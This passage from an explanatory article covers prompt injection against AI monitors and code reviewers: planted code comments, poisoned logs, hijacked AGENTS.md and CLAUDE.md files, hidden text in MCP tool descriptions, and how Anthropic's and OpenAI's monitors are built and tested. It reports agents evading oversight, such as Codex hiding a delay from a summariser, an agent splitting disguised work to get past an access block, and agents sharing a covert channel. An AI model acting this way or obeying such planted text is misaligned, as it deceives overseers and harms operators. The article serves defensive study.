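However, a balanced total can hide real effects that cancel out. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, kept the code the same and changed only the description of its author. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 12 flaws only when the code was attributed to a junior developer, and 15 others only when it was attributed to a senior security engineer. Thornton ran each combination once, so we can't tell which of the 101 changes were random and which were due to the comments. The comments do seem to have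 affected the verdicts on one Java program, which involved a multi-step permission check. Three models missed its flaw after the adversarial comments were added.

A warning in the prompt may prevent some of these failures. The commercial models lost 14 detections to the adversarial comments under a standard prompt, but only 4 when the prompt included an instruction to treat all comments as untrusted. They lost 10 under a prompt that prescribed a fixed method of analysis.

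All 100 programs contained a flaw, so a model that called every program vulnerable would have scored 100%. For the same reason, Thornton could not measure the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless items that a monitor blocks.

### Static analysis as a cross-check

In a further 4,646 evaluations, Thornton tested four defences on four of the commercial models. The best defence used static analysis tools, which check code for known kinds of fault without running it. Thornton gave the model a tool's finding, including the suspected flaw and its line number, and asked whether the finding was correct. With this defence, the detection rate was 96.9%, compared with about 92.5% without any defence, and the models caught 27 of 57 flaws they had previously missed.

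That result probably makes the method look better than it would be in practice. Thornton had checked beforehand that static analysis could detect every flaw in the set, so the findings pointed the models towards the right answer. Real tools miss many flaws and raise false alarms about good code.

The defences must also have been tested on a different mix of programs and comments from the baseline, since the extra evaluations work out at about 290 per model for each defence and the baseline used 100. Another defence, which warned the model about suspicious comments, recovered none of the 57 missed flaws but still scored 95.1%. Some of every defence's apparent gain over the baseline may therefore come from an easier mix.

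Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, ran a harder test of static analysis on real C and C++ functions, using versions from before and after developers fixed a vulnerability. Their own analyser wrote notes on the code. Some notes stated which safety checks the code contained, and others raised concerns about missing ones. Adding all the true notes raised accuracy by only two points in the two model configurations that received them, a difference that could easily be chance.

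False notes had more effect, but mainly when they were reassuring. Liu and Gao compared false notes with true notes about the same operations. A false assurance that a missing check was present lowered detection by up to 19 points. A false alarm about a repaired function did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven configurations, and raised it in some. The models typically looked for the supposedly missing check, found it and cleared the function.

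This helps explain why Thornton's method did so well. Its findings were all alarms, and all pointed to real flaws. An operator who adds static analysis to a monitor should therefore use it mainly to suggest places to look. The monitor should give much less weight to a report that a file is clean, and should check any assurance before relying on it.

### One hundred malicious scripts

Cloudflare hosts small programs called Workers for its customers. In March 2026, its threat team was investigating a surge in scripts that used Workers to relay other internet traffic. One script contained thousands of lines of repetitive comments in several languages, telling AI reviewers that the code was harmless. According to Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026), published in April, the team then tested whether such comments work.

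In a preliminary test on short excerpts, planted comments mostly made models more suspicious. The main experiment used 100 whole scripts that Cloudflare had confirmed as malicious or abusive. About half were for phishing and a third for relaying traffic. Cloudflare made 23 versions of each script, with up to 1,000 comments scattered between the statements, and asked seven unnamed models for a verdict, using 18,400 calls in total.

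Cloudflare grouped the results for English comments by how much of the file the planted text occupied:

| Planted comments as a share of the file | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| None | 67.3% |
| Under 1% | 53.3% |
| 1–10% | 77.0% |
| 25–50% | 97.9% |
| Over 50% | 98.9% |

Cloudflare concluded that a few reassuring comments can make a model more likely to return a "benign" verdict, while many look like fraud. Both effects are plausible, but this table is poor evidence for them because the share depends on file size as well as the amount of planted text.

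Suppose the planted comments take up 20 KB. In a 60 KB script they would make up a quarter of the new file, but in a 4 MB script only about 0.5%. The group with under 1% therefore contains a disproportionate number of very large files, and the groups with the highest shares contain mostly small ones. Size alone makes an enormous difference to detection:

| File size | Scripts | No planted comments | 1 comment | 20 comments |
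|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 93.7% | 99.0% |
| 100–500 KB | 18 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 500 KB–1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 65.2% | 63.6% |
| 1–3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 69.6% | 72.5% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 13.6% | 12.3% |

The models caught nearly all the small scripts even without planted comments, so a detection rate of 99% among files full of comments isn't surprising. They caught only 12 to 18% of files over 3 MB, with or without comments. Weighting each row by its number of scripts gives an overall detection rate of 66.8% with no planted comments and 66.9% with 20. Comparing the same files eliminates the 14-point drop, although a small effect may remain in the largest ones, where detection fell by about five points.

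The largest files also exceeded the models' input limits, which ranged from 376 KB to 2.8 MB. No model could read all of a script over 3 MB, and some of the malicious code may have been in the part that Cloudflare cut. Cloudflare also blames dilution. Even when the whole file fitted, a few malicious lines were hard to find among thousands from a standard software library, so an attacker could hide code this way without addressing the AI.

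### One model that did change its verdicts

Cloudflare's results for individual models are better evidence of the comments' effect, because each model reviewed the same 100 scripts however many comments were planted. One of the cheaper models' detection rate fell from 90% with no planted comments to 67% with 20, and was 72% with 1,000. Another cheaper model's rate rose from 65% to 75% and then to 91%. With 20 comments, none of the other five models' rates changed by more than six points. The average over all seven was 68% with no planted comments, 67% with 20 and 75% with 1,000.

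The model whose detection rate fell so far may not have been a good detector to begin with. It had the smallest input limit, 376 KB, and 46 of the scripts were larger than 500 KB. To reach 90%, it must have flagged at least 36 of those 46 without reading them in full. It may have tended to call any script malicious, in which case the comments weakened that tendency. Cloudflare tested no harmless scripts, so there is no way to check.

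With 1,000 repeated comments, two of the most capable models sometimes refused to answer or returned garbled text instead of giving a verdict. Cloudflare left these replies out of its comparison by comment share, so the rates near 99% cover only replies with a usable verdict.

### Whether to strip the comments

Cloudflare calls removing comments before a model reads the code "trivial but highly effective", while Thornton advises against it because weaker models performed worse without the helpful context in the comments.

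Thornton's evidence that stripping comments hurts detection is weak. DeepSeek Chat's detection rate fell from 93% to 89% after stripping, but 89% is also its rate on the versions that never had comments. Thornton treated the same four-point gap as non-significant when the comments seemed to help. Sonar Pro's rate fell by one point, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 improved.

Cloudflare did not report testing whether stripping comments helps. Its figures suggest that stripping them would help the one model they misled, but would also remove a useful warning from the model whose detection rose to 91%.

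The studies also differ in ways that make their advice hard to compare:

| | Thornton | Cloudflare |
|---|---|---|
| Question for the model | Does this code contain a flaw? | Is this script malicious? |
| Files | Written for the test, mostly 15–60 lines | Real scripts, up to 6.3 MB |
| Planted text | Specific claims about the code | General claims that the script is harmless |
| Detection without planted text | 53–96% | 59–90% |
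| Models | Eight, named | Seven, unnamed |

In a short program by an honest developer, comments may explain what the code is supposed to do, which helps a reviewer notice when it does something else. They are less useful in a script whose author wants to deceive the reviewer. Removing comments before review is therefore easier to justify for a malware scanner than for a tool that reviews colleagues' work.

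An operator can also have a model review the code twice, once with comments and once without. Thornton tested this and counted a flaw as detected if either review found it. The detection rate was 96.1%, at twice the cost. But a second review gives the model another chance to flag the code, so detection would probably rise even if comments made no difference, and false positives would rise with it.

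### Does a checkable fact protect a verdict?

Thornton suggests that code reviewers resist planted text because they can check the code for a vulnerability. The quality of a scientific paper is a matter of judgement, and in the peer-review experiments a hidden sentence could control some models' verdicts almost completely. However, those sentences told the model what to recommend, while Thornton's comments mostly made false claims about the code. This difference in the planted text could explain the contrasting results as much as the kind of question does.

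Melo, Fogliato and colleagues (2026) provide a closer test in *SEVRA-BENCH*. They reversed real security fixes to bring back the original flaws and submitted each change with various misleading descriptions. Eight AI review agents then approved or rejected each submission. The agents were more easily misled when a description relied on evidence they couldn't access than when they could check it against the change itself. Of the changes that one model, GLM-5, approved with the most effective type of description, it rejected over 80% with other types.

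The agent could check the flaw equally well in every version, but that alone did not protect its verdict. It also mattered whether the agent could check the excuse for the flaw. The approval rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because Melo and colleagues kept only submissions that had already fooled at least one of two weaker agents.

The effect also depends on how hard a flaw is to recognise. Shahriar and colleagues found that the description of the author changed detection by an average of 8.6 points for flaws with a recognisable pattern and 17.0 points for flaws that require reasoning about how the program behaves. This fits Thornton's results, since many of the 100 programs contained familiar flaws and the Java program that fooled three models needed several steps of reasoning. But when the prompt stressed either the problems false alarms cause or the danger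 of missing a flaw, the two kinds of flaw were almost equally affected, at 24.8 and 25.7 points.

In the same experiments, false alarms rose almost exactly as much as correct detections. The cues made models more or less likely to call code vulnerable, but no better at telling vulnerable code from safe code. An operator who tests a monitor only on vulnerable code could easily mistake such a change for an improvement.

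A claim that code was already approved may also have more effect in the prompt than in a code comment. When Shahriar and colleagues told Llama 3.3 in the prompt that an earlier analysis had marked the code safe, its detection rate was 41 points lower than when they told it the opposite. When Thornton put claims of earlier approval in code comments, the model's detection rate fell by only one point. Shahriar and colleagues used harder, real code and compared two opposing cues, so position can't account for the whole difference. Still, operators should be wary of copying an earlier verdict into a monitor's instructions.

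Liu and Gao provide the most direct evidence that a model may not dispute a false comment even when it can check the comment against the code. Reading the function was enough to disprove each of their false assurances. In ordinary reviews, DeepSeek's chat model disputed a false note in 80% of its answers when the note was an alarm, but in only 28% when it was an assurance. When a separate request told the same model to check each claim against the code, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances.

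Asking the model to verify the assurances during its review did not reliably help. The best wording raised accuracy under false assurances by 18 points on the functions used to choose it, but on new functions the gain was much smaller and could have been chance. Liu and Gao had more success when they first used a separate request to check every claim, then gave the reviewer a list of the claims the code contradicted. On 300 new pairs of functions, this raised the DeepSeek model's detection under false assurances from 54% to 66%, with no loss when the assurances were true. A Qwen model's detection rose from 78% to 84%, an increase too small to rule out chance.

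## Why does an agent's access to its environment make its monitor easier to attack?

An agent's access to files, tools and websites makes its monitor easier to attack because each is another place to leave text for the monitor to read. A chatbot's monitor reads a conversation that the user has also read, but a coding agent's monitor may read logs, web pages and project files that no person has opened. That text may come from a stranger or from the agent itself.

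### What a monitor reads and who can write it

An operator can map the problem by listing everything the monitor reads and who can write each part. This is a typical list for a coding agent that has web access, a code repository and a shell (a program for running typed commands):

| What the monitor may read | Who can write it | Does a person normally view it? |
|---|---|---|
| User messages | The user | Yes |
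| The agent's prose | The agent | Yes, at least the final answer |
| Tool-call arguments | The agent, sometimes copying from a file or page | Rarely, if approval is automatic |
| Repository files | Developers, outside contributors, installed packages, the agent | Only the few under review |
| Commit messages | Developers, outside contributors, the agent | Usually, when reviewing a change |
| Logs | Any program, including those that record strangers' input, and the agent | Rarely |
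| Tool descriptions | Whoever provides the tool | Rarely after installation |
| Tool outputs | Websites, outside services, the agent's own scripts | Rarely |

Tool-call arguments are the details an agent passes to a tool, such as the exact command to run. A commit message is the note attached to a saved set of changes. A tool description explains to the model what a tool does and when to use it.

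The agent can write to six of these eight inputs. It can even control a tool's output by writing and running a script that prints any sentence.

The last column depends on people's habits. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and that people who see many prompts stop paying close attention to them. Text can therefore appear on someone's screen without that person really reading it.

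### A rough count of exposed inputs

Counting the exposed inputs to each agent's monitor makes agents easier to compare, though this count is only an illustration, not an established measure. An input is exposed if the monitor reads it, an untrusted party can write it, and no person normally views it. The agent counts as an untrusted party because the monitor is there to check it.

A chat-only agent's monitor reads two inputs, the user's messages and the agent's prose. The user sees both, so neither is exposed. A coding agent's monitor reads eight inputs, and five are exposed: tool-call arguments, repository files, logs, tool descriptions and tool outputs. The other three are the user's messages, which are trusted, and the agent's prose and commit messages, which people normally view.

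The count rises to seven if the agent runs overnight and its owner accepts the changes without reading the prose or the commit messages. It falls to one if the monitor reads only user messages and tool calls, as the monitor in Anthropic's auto mode does.

When an agent delegates part of its work to a second agent, the second agent receives the first agent's instructions in place of the user's messages, and the user may never read those instructions. A monitor that reads only the second agent's session would treat the whole task as authorised by the user. Anthropic therefore also checks the instructions when the first agent hands them over.

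A chat with a count of zero can still be unsafe, because a user can paste in a passage that contains invisible characters. One short settings file and a million lines of logs also count the same, so the count can't predict how often attacks succeed. It is most useful when an operator is about to give an agent a new tool, because it shows which new text the monitor will have to read.

### Text that comes back as evidence

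Text that an agent writes to a file can look like independent evidence when the agent reads it back later. Suppose an agent runs half of a project's tests but writes in a results file that all the tests passed. When it reads the file an hour later, the transcript contains the claim twice, once in the agent's own words and once as a tool output, and a monitor comparing the two will find that they agree. If the monitor receives only the latest part of a long session, it may not see the step in which the agent wrote the file.

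Some models readily follow instructions in the records they read. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) planted commands in cloud logs and asked AI agents to investigate the faults the logs described. One command would give a program more powerful permissions. Mistral's Devstral 2 issued it in all five trials, and its stated reason was that the logs documented the solution.

Planted text becomes more convincing when another AI repeats it. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* describes an August 2026 demonstration by Tenet, a startup that sells protection against rogue agents. Tenet sent a false error report to Sentry, a service that developers use to track faults. Sentry's AI agent, Seer, adopted the report's proposed fix as its own. A coding agent trusted Seer and had no sign that the fix came from an outsider, so it ran the attacker's code.

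NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* shows how a hijacked agent can pass an instruction to the AI that checks its work. NVIDIA's red team, which attacks systems to test them, built a small project that used a malicious software package. A developer asked OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to change a greeting. The package wrote an AGENTS.md file, which Codex treated as the project's instructions.

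Codex added a five-minute delay to the program, as instructed in the file. In a comment, it also asked any AI summariser not to mention the delay, and the summary that accompanied the finished change didn't mention it. A person who relied on that summary would have approved the change without knowing about the delay, though the summariser wasn't a monitor and gave no verdict.

This attack needs a malicious package that can already run code, so OpenAI concluded in August 2025 that the attack did not add significantly to the existing risk of malicious packages, and planned no changes. NVIDIA called this a fair assessment. Through the agent, the attacker still gained a change to the project's own code with an innocent description. However, anyone who read the changed lines would have seen the delay and the comment. NVIDIA describes a single demonstration and gives no success rate.

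### Text that waits for a later reader

Text in a file or an agent's memory can affect sessions long after the one in which it arrived. Microsoft (2026) found companies trying to use this for advertising. Their websites had "Summarize with AI" buttons that opened the visitor's AI assistant with a prefilled message, which contained a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source.

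Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 such prompts from 31 companies in links sent by email. The companies were all real businesses, and one sold security products. Microsoft did not count how many prompts worked, and says the effect varied between assistants and over time. The buttons also show that a user can send a "user message" that someone else wrote.

If a monitor kept notes on trusted packages or past decisions, a single false note planted among them could influence many later verdicts. An auditor who examined only the session with the wrong verdict would miss the injection, because it happened in an earlier session.

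In Anthropic's auto mode, an agent can edit files inside the project folder without sending the edits to the monitor, since developers can review them later in the version history. This saves time on ordinary coding. A separate scanner looks for injected instructions when the agent reads a file, so the first check on a planted instruction may come only when an agent reads it back.

Agents can also share a place to write that their operator did not intend them to share. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another. They all installed software from the same internal package repository, and the permission to install packages also let them create folders there. They used these folders to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. An operator who inspected only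 each agent's workspace would have missed this channel.

Some monitors open files and search logs themselves rather than relying on a prepared transcript. This lets them find evidence that the agent never mentioned, but it also lets an attacker reach them directly by planting text where they are likely to look. The agent doesn't have to read that text or copy it into its transcript.

A 2026 presentation at the security conference Black Hat examined this risk for AI agents that investigate hacked computers. In its scenario, the attacker had already taken over a Windows machine, and an AI agent could collect data from it through an investigation tool. The attacker therefore controlled much of what the agent would read. Such tools often run with high privileges, so Check Point's warning about models that can run commands applies here too.

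### Instruction files and skills

Repository instruction files are an attractive place for outsiders to plant instructions because agents are supposed to obey these files. Prompt Security showed that the code editor VS Code loads a repository's AGENTS.md automatically, and demonstrated that instructions in that file could make an agent email internal data to someone outside the organisation. A contributor who can edit the file can therefore change the agent's task without sending it a message.

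In February 2026, an automated GitHub account tried to control an AI code reviewer by changing its instruction file. *hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026) describes a proposed change to the project ambient-code/platform that replaced 109 lines of CLAUDE.md, the instruction file for Claude Code. The new lines directed the reviewer to make an unauthorised edit and post a false comment approving the proposal. This is close to a direct attack on a monitor, because the reviewer's job was to judge the change that contained the new instructions.

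The reviewer, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, refused to follow the instructions and warned the maintainers. The attacker tried again with a version that looked like ordinary review guidelines, and the reviewer refused again.

The project had made the attack much easier than necessary by letting any GitHub user start a review and by loading CLAUDE.md from the attacker's copy of the project. If it had loaded the file from its own approved copy, the attacker's text would have stayed out of the trusted instructions. The reviewer could still have read the attacker's version as part of the proposed change.

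The project let the reviewer read proposals and comment on them, but not edit files. A fooled reviewer therefore couldn't have made the unauthorised edit, but it could have posted the false approval. Restricting a monitor's tools limits what else an attacker can make it do, but does little to protect its verdict. The two refusals are encouraging, though they involve only one model and one attacker.

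The same account also put malicious text in less obvious places. In a Microsoft project, the visible change was a single character, but the branch (a separate line of work in a repository) had a command in its name. In a DataDog project, the commands were in file names. These attacks targeted ordinary scripts, not AI models. But a monitor that reviews a repository may also receive such names, so Sharma's examples are useful additions to any list of fields that outsiders can write.

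Skills, the add-on instructions that give an agent extra abilities and can include scripts, create a similar problem. *Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt Injections* (2025) explains that Claude loads each skill's name and description into the system prompt at the start, and the rest when it needs the skill. Every line of a skill is normally an instruction, so a filter that looks for instructions where there should be only data is useless here because it would flag every legitimate skill too.

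Skills are hard for people to check because the files can be long and refer to other files or code. *MalSkillBench* (2026) notes that almost anyone can publish a skill through public registries and that researchers have already found malicious ones there. The harmful part may be in the description, the instructions or an attached script, so a monitor that reads only the main file can miss it.

*Skill-Inject* (2026) illustrates why a monitor may not be able to judge a skill's safety from its wording alone. Its test set contains 30 plainly harmful instructions and 41 that could be legitimate or harmful depending on the situation. For example, an instruction to upload a backup might be routine if the company owns the destination and theft if it doesn't, so a monitor has to know the company's rules to tell the difference.

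### Tool descriptions

Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for offering tools to AI models. The program that provides the tools, called an MCP server, also supplies their names and descriptions. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) points out that the model cannot check whether a description matches what the tool does. Its example is a malicious tool whose description says the model must call it after every other tool for a "security check". Each call would pass the other tool's output to the attacker.

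A person may approve a tool after seeing less of its description than the model does. *MCP-38* (2026) lists tool descriptions containing instructions that the reviewer's interface does not show, including text hidden with zero-width characters. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examines the same problem with tag characters in three independently written servers.

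Some techniques in that paper don't need invisible characters. One puts an instruction about a trusted email tool into the description of an unrelated tool, so someone who carefully inspects the email tool will find nothing wrong. Another puts the instruction in the description of a single setting, phrased as advice on how to fill it in, which got it past a filter that searched for suspicious words.

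A monitor may need tool descriptions to understand what a call will do. If it gets them from the same server as the agent, a false description can mislead both. For example, a description might present a tool that uploads files as a harmless formatter, and every call to it would then look reasonable. *MCPTox* (2025) found that injections written for ordinary documents became much less effective when moved into tool descriptions, so an operator can't use document tests to estimate this risk.

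There was little sign of widespread abuse in 2025. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) found only six cases of suspicious descriptions in one public registry. Four were demonstrations, and the other two could lead a model to confuse one tool with another. The count doesn't cover other registries, and it may be out of date because a server can change its descriptions later.

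### Logs that record what strangers type

Logs let outsiders write to an organisation's internal records without breaking in. A web server records the address each visitor requests and the User-Agent, a line in which the visitor's software identifies itself. A login system records the usernames people try. The visitor chooses all of this text. As Shah notes, an ordinary user can often get text into a log by triggering an error, because the error message usually includes the input that caused it.

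LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs* demonstrated the problem in 2025 with three kinds of log that security teams commonly collect. The author hid instructions in a web visitor's User-Agent, in a login name for a remote server, and in the name and domain fields of a failed Windows login. Three models then summarised the logs, and each reported a false source address. In the Windows example, the summary also blamed a payroll computer, which could send investigators to the wrong machine.

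Windows documentation gave a limit of 20 characters for the login name, but the log accepted 120 in each of the two fields. Each demonstration shows one result from an unnamed model, so the demonstrations don't measure how often the method works. They do show that a wrong summary can look completely normal, since a reader would have to compare the summary with the original log to notice the changed address.

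The attack has also worked on a commercial product. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025) describes how text in a User-Agent could control Google's AI assistant when a customer asked about recent activity. The customer could see the planted text only by clicking to expand the details. Google's fix was to stop displaying clickable links in log summaries, which protects people from being led to a fraudulent page. Tenable's description of the fix doesn't mention any change that would keep planted text from distorting the summary.

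Blocking an attack can even help deliver its hidden instruction. In another of Tenet's demonstrations, Cloudflare blocked a suspicious request and logged it word for word. The request contained an instruction that, according to SC Media, looked like data from a security scanner. When someone asked Claude Code to review the event, the agent took the logged text as advice, redirected the organisation's domain to the attacker, and reported the issue as resolved. SecurityWeek reports that this worked in nine of ten attempts.

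Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, come closest to measuring the effect on a monitor. They generated artificial security logs and added planted text to 120 malicious entries in each test. GPT-4o mini then labelled the entries, summarised them or recommended a response. With no special defence, the planted text succeeded this often:

| Planted text | Labelling | Summarising | Recommending a response |
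|---|---|---|---|
| Order to ignore earlier instructions | 0% | 7% | 9% |
| False claim of authority | 68% | 49% | 34% |
| Imitation of the end of the log | 17% | 96% | 39% |
| Text made to look encoded | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The model never labelled a malicious entry benign when the planted text was an order to ignore instructions or looked encoded, so it could recognise the attacks in the logs. But when the planted text was a false claim that an administrator had approved the entry, the model labelled the entry benign in about two thirds of cases.

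Summaries failed differently. When the planted text imitated the end of the log, the model hardly ever gave an explicit "benign" label, but nearly all of its summaries left out the attack, played it down or implied that nobody needed to act. An operator who counted only wrong labels would miss almost all of these failures.

Pandey and Bhujang's strongest defence cut the average attack success rate from 26.6% to 11.8%. Both averages include the two kinds of text that rarely worked. For the other two, which a sensible attacker would choose, the average fell from about 50% to 24%, and this better reflects the remaining risk. The study used one small, older model and no real logs, so current monitors may do much better or worse. The differences between tasks are more informative than the exact percentages.

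Shah tested eight models as agents that could issue commands as well as read logs. The test software recorded the commands without running them. Each model went through 160 trials with planted commands and 50 with harmless logs. These are the results for five models that Shah had told to investigate and fix problems:

| Model | Issued the planted command | Issued any dangerous command | Issued one after reading a harmless log |
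|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 19.4% | 0% |

Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands about as often after harmless logs as after planted ones, so its total of 15.6% is no evidence that planted text made it more dangerous overall. Sonnet 4.6 never issued the planted command, but it devised dangerous commands of its own in 19.4% of trials with planted text and in none with harmless logs, so the text seems to have influenced it anyway.

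When Shah told the models to report their findings and make no changes, only Llama still issued planted commands at a meaningful rate, 30%. This is reassuring for read-only monitors, which have no need to run commands. But their verdicts can still be wrong, and Shah did not measure that.

Shah also ran the logs through commercial prompt-injection filters, which are themselves simple monitors. Microsoft's filter detected one of the 32 attacks and Google's detected none, but both recognised the same planted text when Shah removed the surrounding log entries. The attacks contained no invisible characters. A dangerous command looked like routine advice among the timestamps, error codes and references to company procedures.

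### Hijacked, mistaken or misleading on purpose

A monitor may find misleading text in an agent's files without knowing how it got there. Anthropic distinguishes four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action: it is overeager, makes an honest mistake, follows an injected instruction, or pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wants its monitor to block the action whatever the reason, because the possible damage is the same. The cause matters more for misleading text, because it determines what the operator has to clean up.

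In a hijacking, an outsider writes the instruction and the agent passes it on. In NVIDIA's Codex demonstration, for example, the agent left a comment for the summariser only because it was following instructions in a planted AGENTS.md file. The operator has to find and remove the original text, or the next agent may follow it too.

An agent can also mislead a monitor by accident. It might write "all tests passed" when some never ran, or copy a false approval from a web page into its notes. A developer could ask an agent to write examples for testing an injection filter. A monitor might later mistake those examples for a real attack, or obey them. Some of Shah's harmless logs described repairs that engineers had already completed, which could lead an agent to repeat them.

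A deceptive agent would write the text to get a result its operator would reject. Anthropic says it does not currently see models pursuing their own goals in practice, but it still withholds the agent's prose from its monitor because a persuasive excuse could lead the monitor to make a bad decision.

An auditor can often recognise a hijacking by finding where the text first appears. If it was in a web page or log before the agent repeated it, the agent probably got it there. If it first appears in the agent's own writing, the auditor still has to decide whether the agent made a mistake or was being deceptive. The agent's recorded reasoning and similar cases from other sessions may help, but they may not settle the question.

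OpenAI's March 2026 account of monitoring its internal coding agents provides some evidence from everyday use. The agents could read the documentation and code of some of the company's safeguards, and sometimes tried to change them. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking had reviewed tens of millions of agent sessions over five months. It read the agents' messages, reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs, normally within 30 minutes of a session ending.

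OpenAI listed attempts to inject prompts into users' input among the misbehaviour it had found. In one case, after an automated program had asked an agent for the time hundreds of times, the agent began to answer with orders to delete files and disregard earlier instructions. OpenAI thought this looked more like extreme confusion than a serious attack. The agent may also have been repeating examples from training meant to teach it to resist such orders.

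A less innocent explanation is that the agent had worked out that it was talking to a program and was trying to stop the requests. Deleting the files the agent named would not obviously have stopped the requests, which counts somewhat against this explanation. In any case, the agent addressed its orders to whatever was sending the requests, not to the monitor.

Another case came closer to an attempt to deceive a monitor. An agent received an "Access is denied" error and looked for ways around it. It disguised suspicious content and split the work into small steps so that none of them looked obviously wrong. Eventually it found an approach that respected the restriction. OpenAI concluded that its own instructions had encouraged this behaviour and rewrote them. Similar incidents then became less common but did not stop.

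OpenAI found no evidence of scheming, in which an agent secretly pursues its own goals. No real session triggered the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for such cases. About 1,000 sessions triggered moderate alerts, many of them during deliberate tests by OpenAI's staff. But the agent that disguised its work did so while trying to complete its assigned task, so operators have to expect misleading text even from agents with no secret goal.

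The monitor found no scheming, but it may have missed some. It flagged every incident that employees had reported separately, but employees would probably miss the best-hidden ones too. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure the monitor's false-negative rate in real use, and under 0.1% of sessions were not monitored at all. The account covers agents in use up to March 2026, and newer ones may behave differently.

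## How much should a monitor be allowed to read?

A monitor that approves an agent's actions one at a time can often work from a few inputs, but a monitor that looks for deception needs the whole record. Each additional input may help the monitor judge, but it may also mislead the monitor if an outsider can write to it. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), an account of tests on one of Anthropic's monitors, describes the same trade-off. A monitor needs enough context to decide well, but too much text brings a risk of prompt injection, higher costs, longer delays and worse performance on long inputs.

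### Three monitors in use

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can both run commands on a developer's computer. By default, both used to stop and ask the user before doing anything outside fixed limits. In the spring of 2026, each company added an option that lets a model give the approval instead, called auto mode in Claude Code and Auto-review in Codex. OpenAI also has an internal monitor that reviews its own staff's coding agent sessions after they end.

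These are the inputs each monitor received in the versions the companies described that spring:

| | Auto mode | Auto-review | OpenAI's internal monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| User messages | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent's visible prose | No | Yes | Yes |
| Agent's private reasoning | No | No | Yes |
| Tool calls | Yes | Relevant ones | Yes |
| Tool outputs | No | Relevant ones | Yes |
| When it checks | Before the action | Before the action | After the session |

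According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the Codex reviewer gets a compact transcript and the exact request it has to decide on. It can also run read-only checks to fill in missing context, but rarely does.

How much a monitor can read also depends on when it runs. Auto mode and Auto-review hold up the agent until they reach a decision, so every extra page of input adds delay and expense at each step. The internal monitor can take longer to review a complete session. It detected an agent disguising suspicious work in small steps, but it can't prevent a deletion that happened before it started reading.

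### Auto mode, step by step

Suppose a user asks Claude Code to fix a failing test, and the agent fetches a web page about the error. Before the agent reads the page, a probe scans the text for attempts to take control of the agent. If the probe finds something suspicious, it adds a warning to distrust the content and return to the user's request, but the agent still receives the text. A false alarm therefore does little harm, but the agent must still resist any planted instruction the probe catches.

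Claude Code lets the agent read and search files or edit the project's own files without consulting the monitor. Most other proposed actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the monitor, a model that Anthropic calls the transcript classifier.

Users can write rules that let certain commands skip this check. Auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code, because otherwise the commands that could do the most damage would never reach the classifier. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of those rules were broad enough to permit arbitrary code.

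The classifier first acts as a fast filter, answering yes or no in a single token, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it clears the action, the action runs. Otherwise, the classifier gets the same input again with a request to reason carefully before deciding. Only the last instruction changes, so the system can reuse most of its earlier processing, and the careful check takes less computation than a fresh one.

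Under its rules, the classifier must judge what a command would do, however harmless it looks. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier has to evaluate the script's contents. It can do this without tool outputs because the agent wrote the script through a tool call, and the classifier's input includes that call.

The classifier also compares the action with what the user asked for. A request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question. Anything the agent decides on its own is unauthorised until the user approves it.

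After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without trying to get around the decision. Control returns to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. False alarms are tolerable on long tasks because the agent can usually recover from a wrong block with a single retry.

When one agent hands work to another, auto mode checks the instructions. It also reviews the second agent's actions when the work comes back, in case a web page or file hijacked that agent. If this review finds a problem, the first agent still receives the results, with a security warning at the top.

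### What the first tests found

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The first came from its employees' ordinary use of Claude Code. The second contained 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent tried to help but went further than the user had authorised. The third contained 1,000 data leaks that Anthropic generated artificially.

| Test | Fast filter alone | With the careful check |
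|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, from 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, from 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions missed, from 1,000 synthetic leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The careful check makes the product usable. In 10,000 harmless calls, it would reduce wrong blocks from about 850 to 40. But it also releases some dangerous actions that the fast filter had caught, and it more than doubled the misses on the overeager set.

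A miss rate of 17% is about nine actions out of 52. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The set also contains only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged afterwards, so it leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may be harder for a classifier to recognise too.

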